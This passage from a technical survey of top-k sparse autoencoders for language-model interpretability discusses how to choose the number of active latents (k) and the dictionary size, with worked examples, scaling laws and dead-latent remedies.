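BatchTopK gives a token more latents when it has more high scores, but a token with more high scores doesn't necessarily contain more features. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) call this variation "largely incidental", because several high scores may reflect redundancy or noise. Their criticism is valid when directions overlap, since two similar latents can both score highly on the same feature. They instead use a small network to predict from the activation vector how many latents it needs. They train this network together with the autoencoder and add a penalty if the average prediction exceeds a set limit.

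Hard selection blocks the gradient that the small network needs, so for most of training SoftSAE multiplies each activation by a weight between 0 and 1. The autoencoder can then pass information through many latents with tiny weights. To prevent this, Stępień and colleagues switch to ordinary top-k selection in the final phase of training.

Yao and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead based $k$ on an outside judgement of a text's complexity. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and conceptual density. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, to predict the rating. On Pythia-70M, its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.72. An S-shaped function converts the prediction into a $k$ between 20 and 320. For example, a list of French job titles got 95 latents and a passage on supersymmetry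 got 298.

At equal sparsity, AdaptiveK had a lower reconstruction error than seven other designs, including top-k and BatchTopK, on eight language models with up to 14 billion parameters. It also scored 0.62, well above top-k at similar sparsity, on a test of whether one can edit a single fact about an entity, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

Yao and Du's results call for caution because they trained every design on only 250,000 activation vectors, compared with the billion tokens that Bussmann and colleagues used, so the rival designs may have been far from their best. Also, in the main experiments, each vector came from the last token of a text, and the rating described the whole text. This is a different problem from choosing how many latents to use for each token, such as a full stop and a technical term in the same sentence.

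AdaptiveK's robustness checks also cast doubt on whether its gains come mainly from adapting $k$. With a gentle conversion function on Gemma 2 2B, $k$ ranged from 143 to 225 and the explained variance was 0.738. With a steep one, $k$ ranged from 58 to 315 and the explained variance was only 0.742, even though the average $k$ rose from 188 to 232. If matching $k$ to complexity were the main source of the gain, the wider range should have improved explained variance noticeably. Some of AdaptiveK's advantage may come from the rest of its training recipe, which includes a small L1 penalty.

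### Overfitting to the training k

One can also change $k$ after training, for instance to get a shorter or more complete description of the same activation vector. When Gao and colleagues tried this with top-k autoencoders, the error kept falling with slightly more active latents than in training, then rose substantially with many more. The effect on downstream loss was milder. They interpreted this as a kind of overfitting to $k$.

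Training never corrects the scores of latents that top-k rejects, so allowing more latents after training can make the reconstruction worse. Suppose $k = 2$ and the centred input is exactly $3d_1 + 2d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular. A third latent's direction $d_3$ has a cosine of 0.5 with $d_1$ and is perpendicular to $d_2$. If encoder and decoder directions are equal, the scores are 3, 2 and 1.5. The first two latents rebuild the input perfectly. Allowing the third adds $1.5\,d_3$, which raises the squared error from 0 to 2.25. The third latent's score comes entirely from its overlap with $d_1$, which the first latent has already accounted for. This does no harm during training, because top-k rejects the third latent.

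The first few extra latents can still help, since some of them detect features that only just missed selection.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, Multi-TopK, computes the reconstruction error at two values of $k$ and trains on a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k).$$

In the example, the second term would include the third latent, so training would push that latent's score down. Adding this term was enough to make the error fall steadily as the number of allowed latents increased, at every setting tested. It also removed the extra error from using a fixed threshold that lets in more than $k$ latents on average. However, the error with exactly $k$ latents was slightly higher.

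Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, took this further with HierarchicalTopK, which averages the error over every number of latents up to a maximum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k_{\max}} \sum_{j=1}^{k_{\max}} \lVert x - \hat x_j \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat x_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ highest-scoring latents. With $k_{\max} = 128$, the top latent contributes to all 128 reconstructions and the last one to a single reconstruction, so training favours putting as much as possible into the first few. (The Matryoshka design does something similar with parts of the dictionary.)

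They trained one such autoencoder with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. With up to 128 active latents, it was about as good as or better than top-k, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders trained separately for each number of active latents. At 64, for example, it explained 85.7% of the variance, compared with 85.8% for a top-k autoencoder trained with 64. The difference was much larger with a single active latent, where it explained 45.7% of the variance and a top-k autoencoder trained with 128 active latents explained 35.0%.

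BatchTopK suffered less from this overfitting. When trained with 128 active latents, it continued to improve up to 512, probably because the number of latents per token already varies during training. But it did badly when Balagansky and colleagues lowered the number of active latents, and many of its latents almost stopped firing. HierarchicalTopK kept more of its latents in use.

A straightforward implementation of HierarchicalTopK needs about seven times as much memory as top-k at 128 latents, so Balagansky and colleagues wrote special GPU code that brought memory and speed back to about the level of top-k. Computing the error at only every eighth value of $j$ worked equally well. HierarchicalTopK also lost accuracy at the top of the range on a second language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, where it was about as accurate as the separately trained autoencoders up to 64 latents but worse at 128.

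### Penalising the rejected scores

Top-k became popular partly because it needs no sparsity penalty, but Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) found in *Beyond the Hard Budget* that adding one can help. They tested two penalties, both applied to the scores before selection, with negative scores set to zero.

The off-support penalty adds up the positive scores that the top-k rule rejects. For the six scores in the previous section (3.1, 2.4, 2.3, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5) with $k = 2$, the penalty is 2.3 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.1. It does not directly shrink the selected activations, and such shrinkage was the main objection to an ordinary L1 penalty.

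The ratio penalty divides the sum of the positive scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. Here that is 8.6 / 4.59, or about 1.87. The square of this ratio, 3.5, is a rough count of the latents that matter. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so training can lower it only by concentrating the scores on fewer latents.

Both penalties skip any latent that the top-k rule doesn't select for any input in the batch. Nothing would counteract a penalty on such a latent, so it would tend to die. In one configuration, removing this exemption raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

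Jacquier and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on image embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole image. The embeddings came from three vision models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and a supervised vision transformer). For each latent, they used the same vision model to score how similar the images that activate it are to one another. With the off-support penalty, this score rose in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and $k$, and reconstruction was about as good as before. The gains varied a lot. On the ImageNet photo collection at $k = 32$, the average score rose from 0.346 to 0.474 for the vision transformer but only from 0.586 to 0.594 for SigLIP2.

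Measuring similarity with the model itself is somewhat circular, so they also used ImageNet's human-made labels. For the vision transformer at $k = 32$, the average share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class rose from 24% to 38%.

The ratio penalty improved these scores less, but it made the autoencoders more robust to changes in $k$. When Jacquier and colleagues allowed more latents than in training, the error of plain top-k rose, while the error with either penalty stayed nearly flat. When they allowed fewer, only the ratio penalty helped. The same gains may not appear in language models, where an autoencoder has to encode every token of a text.

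### Turning top-k dictionaries into threshold ones

An easier way to let the number of active latents vary is to train with top-k and replace it with a threshold afterwards. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, did this for 256 dictionaries covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents and most of them trained with $k = 50$. They rescaled each latent so that its decoder direction had length one, adjusting the encoder to match. They then chose a threshold that lets through 50 latents on average over the training text.

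Zhengfu He and colleagues wanted to set L0 in advance without switching off a latent at inference just because others scored higher. The drawback is that the average number of active latents stays at the chosen value only on text like the training text. They trained on passages of 1,024 tokens. On documents of 8,192 tokens, the average rose from 50 to 55, and the error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data.

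Switching to a threshold has little effect on explained variance. Balagansky and colleagues tested autoencoders with 64 active latents and found that the switch lowered explained variance from 85.8% to 85.1% for top-k. It raised explained variance by about 0.1 percentage points for BatchTopK, as expected, since BatchTopK is meant to be used with a threshold.

### Which changes affect the concepts

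The Llama Scope conversion only changes which borderline activations are kept. The directions in the dictionary stay the same, so a latent may fire on slightly different tokens but still detects the same thing.

The other methods change training, so they could produce different concepts. For BatchTopK and Multi-TopK, the evidence here is only about reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues expected BatchTopK to be about as interpretable as top-k but did not test this. In later tests on artificial data, BatchTopK recovered the planted features poorly. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the selection rule has a modest effect on concepts. They compared top-k and ReLU dictionaries for the same layer of Llama and found that latents in one usually had much closer counterparts in the other than would be expected by chance. They also had GPT-4o rate 768 latents for how consistent their themes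 were, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two designs. The ratings were based on only the 20 strongest examples for each latent, so they would not have shown differences in weak activations.

HierarchicalTopK and the added penalties seem to make a difference in those weak activations. Top-k and BatchTopK autoencoders trained with 128 active latents tended to get lower automated interpretability scores than those trained with 32, while HierarchicalTopK scored almost the same at both levels. AdaptiveK's editing results may also reflect different latents, but those results are hard to interpret because its training set was small.

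Jacquier and colleagues make the most direct comparison because they trained with and without the off-support penalty from the same random starting point, which let them follow individual latents. In the case they show, the latent kept its concept, but its similarity score rose from 0.528 without the penalty to 0.865 with it. They separately compared equally ranked latents. With the penalty, even the weakest activating images contained the main concept, whereas the weaker images were less consistent without it. The penalty seems to make a latent fire more selectively for a concept it would have learned anyway.

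## What happens when k is too small or too large

Choosing $k$ amounts to claiming that about $k$ features are present in each activation vector. If activation vectors are sums of features, $k$ can be too small or too large, and either error might change what the latents detect. Papers rarely describe the choice this way. They usually train dictionaries at several values of $k$ and plot reconstruction error against L0, which makes $k$ look like a preference between more accurate reconstruction and fewer active latents.

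### Too few latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Sparse but Wrong* (2026) that when $k$ is too small, training favours latents that mix features. Their smallest case has two perpendicular features, two latents and $k = 1$. Suppose the features are tennis and Wimbledon, each with a strength of 1 when present. Tennis occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on 40%, and neither occurs on 20%. Each latent uses one direction for both its encoder and its decoder.

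The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. It reconstructs tennis perfectly, but on an input with both features it has to leave one out, giving a squared error of 1. If the tennis latent is tilted towards Wimbledon, so that its direction is $0.6 f_1 + 0.4 f_2$ rescaled to length one, it reconstructs tennis alone slightly worse and the combination much better.

| Input | Share of inputs | Error with tennis and Wimbledon latents | Error with the tennis latent tilted | Error with tennis and an equal mixture |
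|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis alone | 40% | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the Wimbledon latent fixed in this comparison. If it can change too, the error disappears (last column). One latent then stands for tennis and the other for tennis plus Wimbledon, so neither stands for Wimbledon alone.

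The argument extends to any number of perpendicular features. Suppose the top-k rule selects latent $i$ but rejects latent $j$, although both features are present with strengths $z_i$ and $z_j$. Tilting latent $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$ lowers the squared error on that input by about $2\varepsilon z_i z_j$. On other inputs the tilt raises the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the overall error. Gradient descent will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

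The incentive exists whenever some inputs contain more than $k$ features. With plain top-k, setting $k$ to the average number of features doesn't remove it, because many inputs will have more than the average. BatchTopK can give those inputs extra latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used BatchTopK to test the prediction on artificial data. One test used five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. The autoencoder recovered all five with an L0 of 2, but with an L0 of 1.8 it drifted away from the correct dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first. When the correlation was negative, that component was negative too. They illustrate this with a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter because the two seldom occur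 together.

There was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated, although the proof implies that a latent should absorb a piece of any feature that gets left out, correlated or not, and always with a positive sign. This is probably because the autoencoder in the proof has no offsets. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so a latent only has to correct for deviations from that average.

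A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were present on an average input. At an L0 of 5, every latent was contaminated, especially the latents for frequent features. The trained autoencoder still had a squared error of only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the true features at the same L0. A researcher using a plot of error against L0 to choose between them would reject the correct dictionary. This weakens any ranking of designs by reconstruction at low L0, including *SAEBench*'s ranking for L0 below 100.

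Setting L0 too high did less harm. At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. Autoencoders that began at 20 and came down to 11 during training found the true features, while those that began at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong latents. The schedules of Makhzani and Frey and of Cheng and colleagues lower $k$ during training, which is at least the safer direction.

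### Estimating a suitable L0

Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model's activation vectors, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a symptom of mixing that they could measure in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their decoder directions will overlap. They therefore average the absolute cosine over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert .$$

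Two latents for perpendicular features have a cosine of zero. If each also contains 0.3 of the same third feature, the cosine rises to 0.09. This change is small for one pair, but widespread mixing detectably raises the average cosine across pairs.

The method is to train dictionaries at a range of L0 values and look for the one with the least overlap. On the artificial data with 50 features, overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to the true value when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into 40 dimensions, which forced them to overlap. In a dictionary with only 25 latents, which causes some mixing of its own, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features present at a time. The right L0 therefore depends on how many features the dictionary has room for.

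They then trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Dictionaries with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of over 100 tasks that tests how well a classifier restricted to a few latents can recognise known properties of a text. Most dictionaries with a listed L0 on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing them, have an L0 below 100, as do most of the Llama Scope dictionaries. If this estimate is right, many of the latents that researchers have named contain pieces of other features.

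The evidence against very low values of L0 is stronger than the evidence for 200 in particular. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and its minimum lay somewhere in that range. For another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU dictionaries for that layer had their minimum at 250 to 300 and suffered less from a high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. The method also assumes that features are directions, which is true of the artificial data by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain top-k, though they expect the results to apply to it too. They recommend using the overlap measure alongside other tests, mainly to rule out values that are clearly wrong.

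Using it also takes a lot of compute, since each L0 value requires a separate training run. A version that adjusts L0 automatically during training worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models.

### Dense solutions

An L0 of 200 is under a tenth of the 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors, but it would be more than a quarter of the 768 entries in GPT-2 small's, where a different problem begins. Any 768 linearly independent directions can reconstruct a 768-entry vector exactly, given the right coefficients. As $k$ approaches 768, the limit on active latents no longer forces the autoencoder to learn directions that are needed only occasionally. It can reconstruct activations well by learning the $k$ directions that explain the most variance and using them on almost every token, much as PCA does.

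Gao and colleagues looked for such solutions by measuring how often the 768 most active latents fire. Dictionaries with many dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, began to appear at around $k = 256$ and were much more common at $k = 512$. Reconstruction error also became much less sensitive to dictionary size at $k = 512$. Some density is unavoidable when $k$ is large relative to the number of latents. With $k = 512$ and 2,048 latents, the average latent is active on a quarter of all tokens, compared with about one token in a thousand when $k = 32$ and there are 32,768 latents.

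A few dense latents do not indicate a problem. Across many GPT-2 small dictionaries, the two densest latents were always the same pair. One is active on about 40% of tokens and becomes more active later in the text, while the other is more active near the beginning. Every token has a position in the text, so it makes sense for a dictionary to represent position often.

To see what $k$ does to the usefulness of latents, Gao and colleagues used two measures besides their token-pattern descriptions. The first, probe loss, asks whether a dictionary contains latents for properties that one would expect a language model to represent. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment and language. For each task they trained a simple classifier on every latent separately and kept the lowest loss:

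$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y \log \sigma(w s_i + b) - (1-y)\log(1 - \sigma(w s_i + b))\big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer (1 or 0), $s_i$ is the score of latent $i$, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted score into a probability. As $k$ increased, probe loss fell and then rose, and results were poor at $k = 512$. Because the classifier uses the score before the top-k selection, probe loss measures how well a latent's encoder direction separates the two classes, not whether the latent fires when it should.

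The second measure, ablation sparsity, is based on the idea that a natural unit should affect only a few of the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues removed one active latent at a time and recorded how the model's score for every possible next token changed, at that position and the ones after it, 16 in all. After subtracting the median change at each position, they computed

$$\frac{1}{16V}\left(\frac{\sum_j \lvert \Delta_j \rvert}{\sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}}\right)^{2},$$

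where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\Delta_j$ runs over all $16V$ changes. The result is roughly the share of predictions affected. With only four changes, (2, 0, 0, 0) would give 25% and (1, −1, 1, −1) would give 100%.

The effect of removing a latent was spread over 10% to 14% of GPT-2's vocabulary, compared with 60% for removing a single entry of the residual stream. Effects became sparser as $k$ rose, until the trend reversed at $k = 512$. Since 10% of the vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens, the latents' effects are sparse mainly in comparison with those of residual stream entries.

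By contrast, descriptions by token pattern generally got worse as $k$ rose, except in the dictionary with $k = 512$ and 2,048 latents, where latents fire so often that almost any pattern fits. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real activations with predictions from the patterns, GPT-2 also did better with smaller $k$.

A small $k$ can mix pieces of several other features into a latent's direction and still leave the latent easy to describe. Only the latent's strongest activations survive, and those are probably the ones that a short token pattern captures best. An easy description is therefore weak evidence that $k$ is right.

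### Latents that drop out under paraphrase

Reconstruction keeps improving well past the point where some activations become unreliable, according to Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They tested whether a latent that is active on a text stays active when someone rewrites the text in other words. They define the sensitivity of latent $i$ as

$$S_i = \Pr\big(\text{latent } i \text{ is active on } x' \,\big|\, \text{latent } i \text{ is active on } x\big),$$

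where $x'$ is a random paraphrase of $x$. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that the meaning had survived.

Huang and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders on GPT-2 small with three dictionary sizes (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three values of $k$ (32, 64 and 128). They trained each of the nine combinations three times and kept everything else fixed. They focused on rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors. The results below are averaged over dictionary sizes.

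| $k$ | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size had little effect on average sensitivity, which was 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the smallest dictionary to the largest. Over the same range of $k$, the squared reconstruction error in the largest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Choosing $k$ by reconstruction error alone would therefore select the setting with the least reliable rare latents.

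The last column of the table shows the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one. When this gap is small, a slight change in wording can swap two latents. In the six-latent example with $k = 2$, latents 2 and 3 score 2.4 and 2.3. Suppose a paraphrase lowers latent 2's score by 0.06 and raises latent 3's by the same amount. The activations change from (3.1, 2.4, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (3.1, 0, 2.36, 0, 0, 0). Latent 2 is no longer active, even though both scores changed by less than 3%.

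Latent 1 was not at risk of dropping out, because its score was 0.8 above the highest rejected score. Huang and colleagues call this distance the active margin, and it was a good predictor of which latents would drop out. They sorted the selected latents into eight equal groups by margin. When the text was paraphrased, 94.1% of the latents in the group with the smallest margins dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the group with the largest.

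They also measured how often a latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than one that stayed, where 0.5 would be chance. The result was 0.728 for the main layer, a weaker relationship than the groups suggest, and between 0.747 and 0.850 for six other layers. A JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern around its learned thresholds, with drop-out rates falling from 61.8% to 1.5%, so the problem isn't limited to top-k.

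A large $k$ may not make any particular activation less reliable. With $k = 3$ in the six-latent example, the highest rejected score is 0.6, and latent 2 scores 1.8 above it. Raising $k$ widens the margin for latents that were already active and admits weaker ones, whose scores are often close together. Much of the fall in average sensitivity may come from these new, weak activations. If so, a researcher could train with a fairly large $k$, to avoid mixing features, and then ignore activations near the cutoff when interpreting a text. Gao and colleagues' finding that a stricter threshold works well after training suggests that little would be lost beyond the detail in the ignored activations.

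Other features of the experiment limit what it can show about $k$. Huang and colleagues trained on individual tokens but measured sensitivity on the average of a text's token vectors, which is a different kind of input. Their definition of "rare" excludes nearly three quarters of the latents in use in the largest dictionary at $k = 128$, because those latents fire on less than 0.5% of vectors. A larger $k$ also makes latents fire more often, so the rare group contains different latents at each value of $k$.

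### Repairing the order at the cutoff

Huang and colleagues tested a penalty on small gaps at the cutoff. It halved the share of crowded inputs, but it also quadrupled the reconstruction error, raised the share of unused latents from about 3% to 27%, and lowered the sensitivity of rare latents by 15.6 percentage points. So crowding at the cutoff can't be the whole explanation.

Their own method adds a loss on pairs of texts, each an original and its paraphrase. For each latent active on the original, the loss compares the latent's score on the paraphrase with a smooth average of the eight scores just below the paraphrase's cutoff. If the latent isn't ahead by at least 0.01, training raises its score relative to those eight. On 1,712 pairs not used to choose the method or its settings, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 points. Reconstruction error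 (0.880 to 0.888) and the number of latents in use hardly changed. On the smaller set used to choose the settings, the gain was 12.3 points.

As a control, Huang and colleagues also measured how often rare latents fired on paraphrases of unrelated texts. The repair raised that rate from 45.2% to 50.7%, and the rate on true paraphrases from 69.0% to 75.5%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from latents firing more readily on any paraphrase, and only a little from their responding to shared meaning. The repair worked less well on other models, adding 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and subtracting 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B.

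### Failure or sensitivity to wording

A latent can correctly drop out when a text is paraphrased. In one of Huang and colleagues' pairs, the original mentions someone's favourite colour and the paraphrase says "most cherished color". A latent for the word "favorite" should drop out, but one for statements about people's tastes should stay. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may track vocabulary or syntax, and leave open whether the latents that drop out represent lost concepts. Their examples can't settle this because they list each latent's rank but not what it detects. Some of the listed latents also had scores of zero or below, so they were never active.

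A better test would keep the wording the same wherever it matters. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) came close in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent and asked for ten new ones like them, without describing the latent. If all 15 passages contain a particular word, the new ones should too. They defined sensitivity as the share of new passages that activate the latent.

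They applied this to a JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents. Most of the latents they tested did well. Even among the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, however, 82 (only about 6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. People compared the missed passages with real activating examples, without knowing which was which, and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the latent. These latents do seem to miss cases of their own concept.

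Tian and colleagues' results don't fully match the pattern in GPT-2. They found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries, whereas Huang and colleagues found almost no effect of size but tested a much narrower range. Tian and colleagues also report that sensitivity rises slightly with "sparsity". If they mean L0 by that, as they do elsewhere in their paper, latents were slightly more reliable at higher L0, at least between 20 and 200 in JumpReLU dictionaries. The harm that Huang and colleagues attribute to a large $k$ may therefore depend on the model, the selection rule or the use of paraphrases.

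## What a larger dictionary gains and what it costs

The other main setting of a top-k autoencoder is the dictionary size $n$. Adding latents lowers the reconstruction error even if $k$ stays the same, because the encoder has more directions to choose from. Gao and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-4, using activation vectors from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, and fitted this formula:

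$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\log k \,-\, 0.017\log n \,-\, 0.042\log k\,\log n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\log k}.$$

The logarithms are natural. $L$ is the squared error after training has converged, divided by the error of always predicting the mean.

### The scaling law

For a fixed $k$, the first term is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 0.017 + 0.042\log k$, so it shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second term depends only on $k$ and is 0.20 for $k = 32$ and 0.18 for $k = 128$.

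| Dictionary size | First term, $k = 32$ | Total error, $k = 32$ | First term, $k = 128$ | Total error, $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

With $k = 32$, making the dictionary 128 times as large cuts the error from 0.42 to 0.30. Raising $k$ to 128 in the smallest dictionary achieves about two-thirds of that improvement. Reaching the same error with $k = 32$ would take about 2.4 million latents.

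Enlarging the dictionary has quickly diminishing returns. With $k = 32$, $\alpha$ is about 0.16, so each doubling of the dictionary reduces the first term by 11%, and halving that term takes about 70 times as many latents. With $k = 128$, $\alpha$ is 0.22 and halving the term takes about 23 times as many. Extra latents are therefore more useful when more latents can be active at once.

The formula applies only when $k$ is small compared with the number of entries in the activation vector. The figure of 0.30 is also an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence.

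### The error that remains

At 16.8 million latents and $k = 32$, the second term makes up two-thirds of the predicted error. Gao and colleagues did not expect this term at first, because a large enough autoencoder can rebuild any input, but the formula fitted much worse without it.

Their tentative explanation is that activation vectors mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones, which in the extreme case are pure noise, are very hard to compress. They trained dictionaries on random vectors with 768 entries, the same number as in GPT-2 small, and the error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.04}$. For real GPT-2 activations, the exponent was about −0.26. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 and over 30 million times as many for noise. The "irreducible" term may therefore be error that shrinks too slowly to notice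 at any dictionary size people can train.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some of the remaining error comes from curvature. Any $k$ decoder directions span a flat subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. If activation vectors lie on a curved surface, a flat patch can match it near one point but departs from it further away. The researchers built 150 artificial surfaces and trained top-k autoencoders with up to 4,096 latents on each. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in error at the largest dictionary size, and the number of dimensions explained 23%. The number of dimensions explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, compared with 9% for curvature. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

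Zaher and colleagues also fitted the first part of the scaling law to 844 open JumpReLU dictionaries covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The exponent varied a lot between layers and was smallest in the middle and at the end of the network. At the same relative depth as the GPT-4 layer, it was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value. The constants above therefore describe one layer and are likely to differ at others. The Gemma results are less conclusive than the artificial ones because most layers have dictionaries of only two sizes and the training budget varied with size. Only six layers had enough sizes to estimate the remaining error separately.

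### Dead latents

The scaling law holds only if the extra latents are used, but without precautions, training often leaves them unused. This happens because a latent that is never in the top k gets no gradient, and as the other latents improve, it becomes even less likely to be selected.

Dead latents become more common as the dictionary grows because a fixed number of activations is spread over more latents. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens. With $k = 32$ and 2 million latents, the average latent is active twice per batch. With 16.8 million, it is active once every four batches. When they took no precautions in their tests on GPT-2 small with about 2 million latents, up to 90% of the latents were dead, meaning they had not been active for 10 million tokens. They also cite an Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents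 use as much compute as live ones and do nothing for reconstruction.

Their first remedy is to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent begins with the same encoder and decoder direction. Training can then move the two apart. To see why this might help, suppose a new latent scores 2 on an input, is the only active latent, and has encoder and decoder directions of length one. If the two directions are the same, adding 2 units of the decoder direction lowers the squared error by 4. If the decoder direction is instead random and happens to be perpendicular to the input, adding 2 units of it raises the squared error by 4. Training then pushes the latent's score down, and it may never be selected again.

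The second remedy, an auxiliary loss called AuxK, gives dead latents a gradient without letting them into the main reconstruction:

1. Reconstruct the input as usual and compute the leftover error, $e = x - \hat x$.
2. Among the latents currently marked as dead, take the 512 with the highest scores.
3. Use only those latents to build an approximation $\hat e$ of the leftover error.
4. Add $\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat e \rVert_2^2$ to the training loss.

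In the earlier six-latent example with $k = 2$, most of the leftover error is the 2.3 units along latent 3's direction. If latents 4 and 5 were dead, the auxiliary loss would tilt their decoder directions towards it. It would then start to raise their scores on similar inputs, and eventually one of them might be selected. Over many inputs, dead latents move towards whatever the live ones reconstruct badly. The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the computation, because the encoder has already calculated all the scores.

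With both remedies, 7% of the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead, or a little over a million. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls these the two standard remedies for top-k training. The Qwen team reports in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) that almost all of its top-k dictionaries, trained with the same auxiliary weight of 1/32, ended with a negligible number of dead latents.

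A latent can avoid the "dead" label by firing once in 10 million tokens, so a live latent isn't necessarily a good one. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), Matching Pursuit left only two latents dead but recovered the true features less well than the paper's own method.

### What the GPT-4 dictionary retained

Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens. As mentioned earlier, its reconstructions reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with 10% of the pretraining compute, yet it scored 98.2% on the loss-recovered scale. Both figures describe the same rise in loss, but the loss-recovered scale compares that rise with the damage done by zeros:

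$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zeros}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zeros}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports losses for another model, Qwen2.5-3B, that show how easy it is to score well on this scale. The intact model has a loss of 2.29. Replacing a layer's activations with zeros raises the loss to 15.98 at layer 12 and 23.30 at layer 24. Both are much worse than guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens, which would give a loss of only about 11.9. A reconstruction that reduced the model to uniform guessing would therefore still score about 30% at layer 12 and 54% at layer 24. A score of 98.2% would mean a loss about 0.25 higher than the intact model's at layer 12 and 0.38 higher at layer 24.

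Increases of that size matter because a language model's loss falls slowly as its developers use more compute. Undoing even a small part of the improvement can be equivalent to throwing away most of the training. The 10% figure is therefore the more informative of the two, although it doesn't show which information the dictionary lost.

A reconstruction with low error can still harm the model's performance. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the first token of a text had an unusually low normalised error, but replacing its vector with the reconstruction harmed performance unusually badly. They think later tokens rely on a large component of that vector, so even a small relative error has wide effects.

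### Tokens, compute and the size of the network

Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly in proportion to $n^{0.65}$, so a dictionary 128 times as large needs about 23 times as many tokens. The encoder scores every latent on every token, so the compute per token also rises about 128-fold, and the total compute rises about 3,000-fold. With $k = 32$, this increase in dictionary size reduces the error from 0.42 to 0.30.

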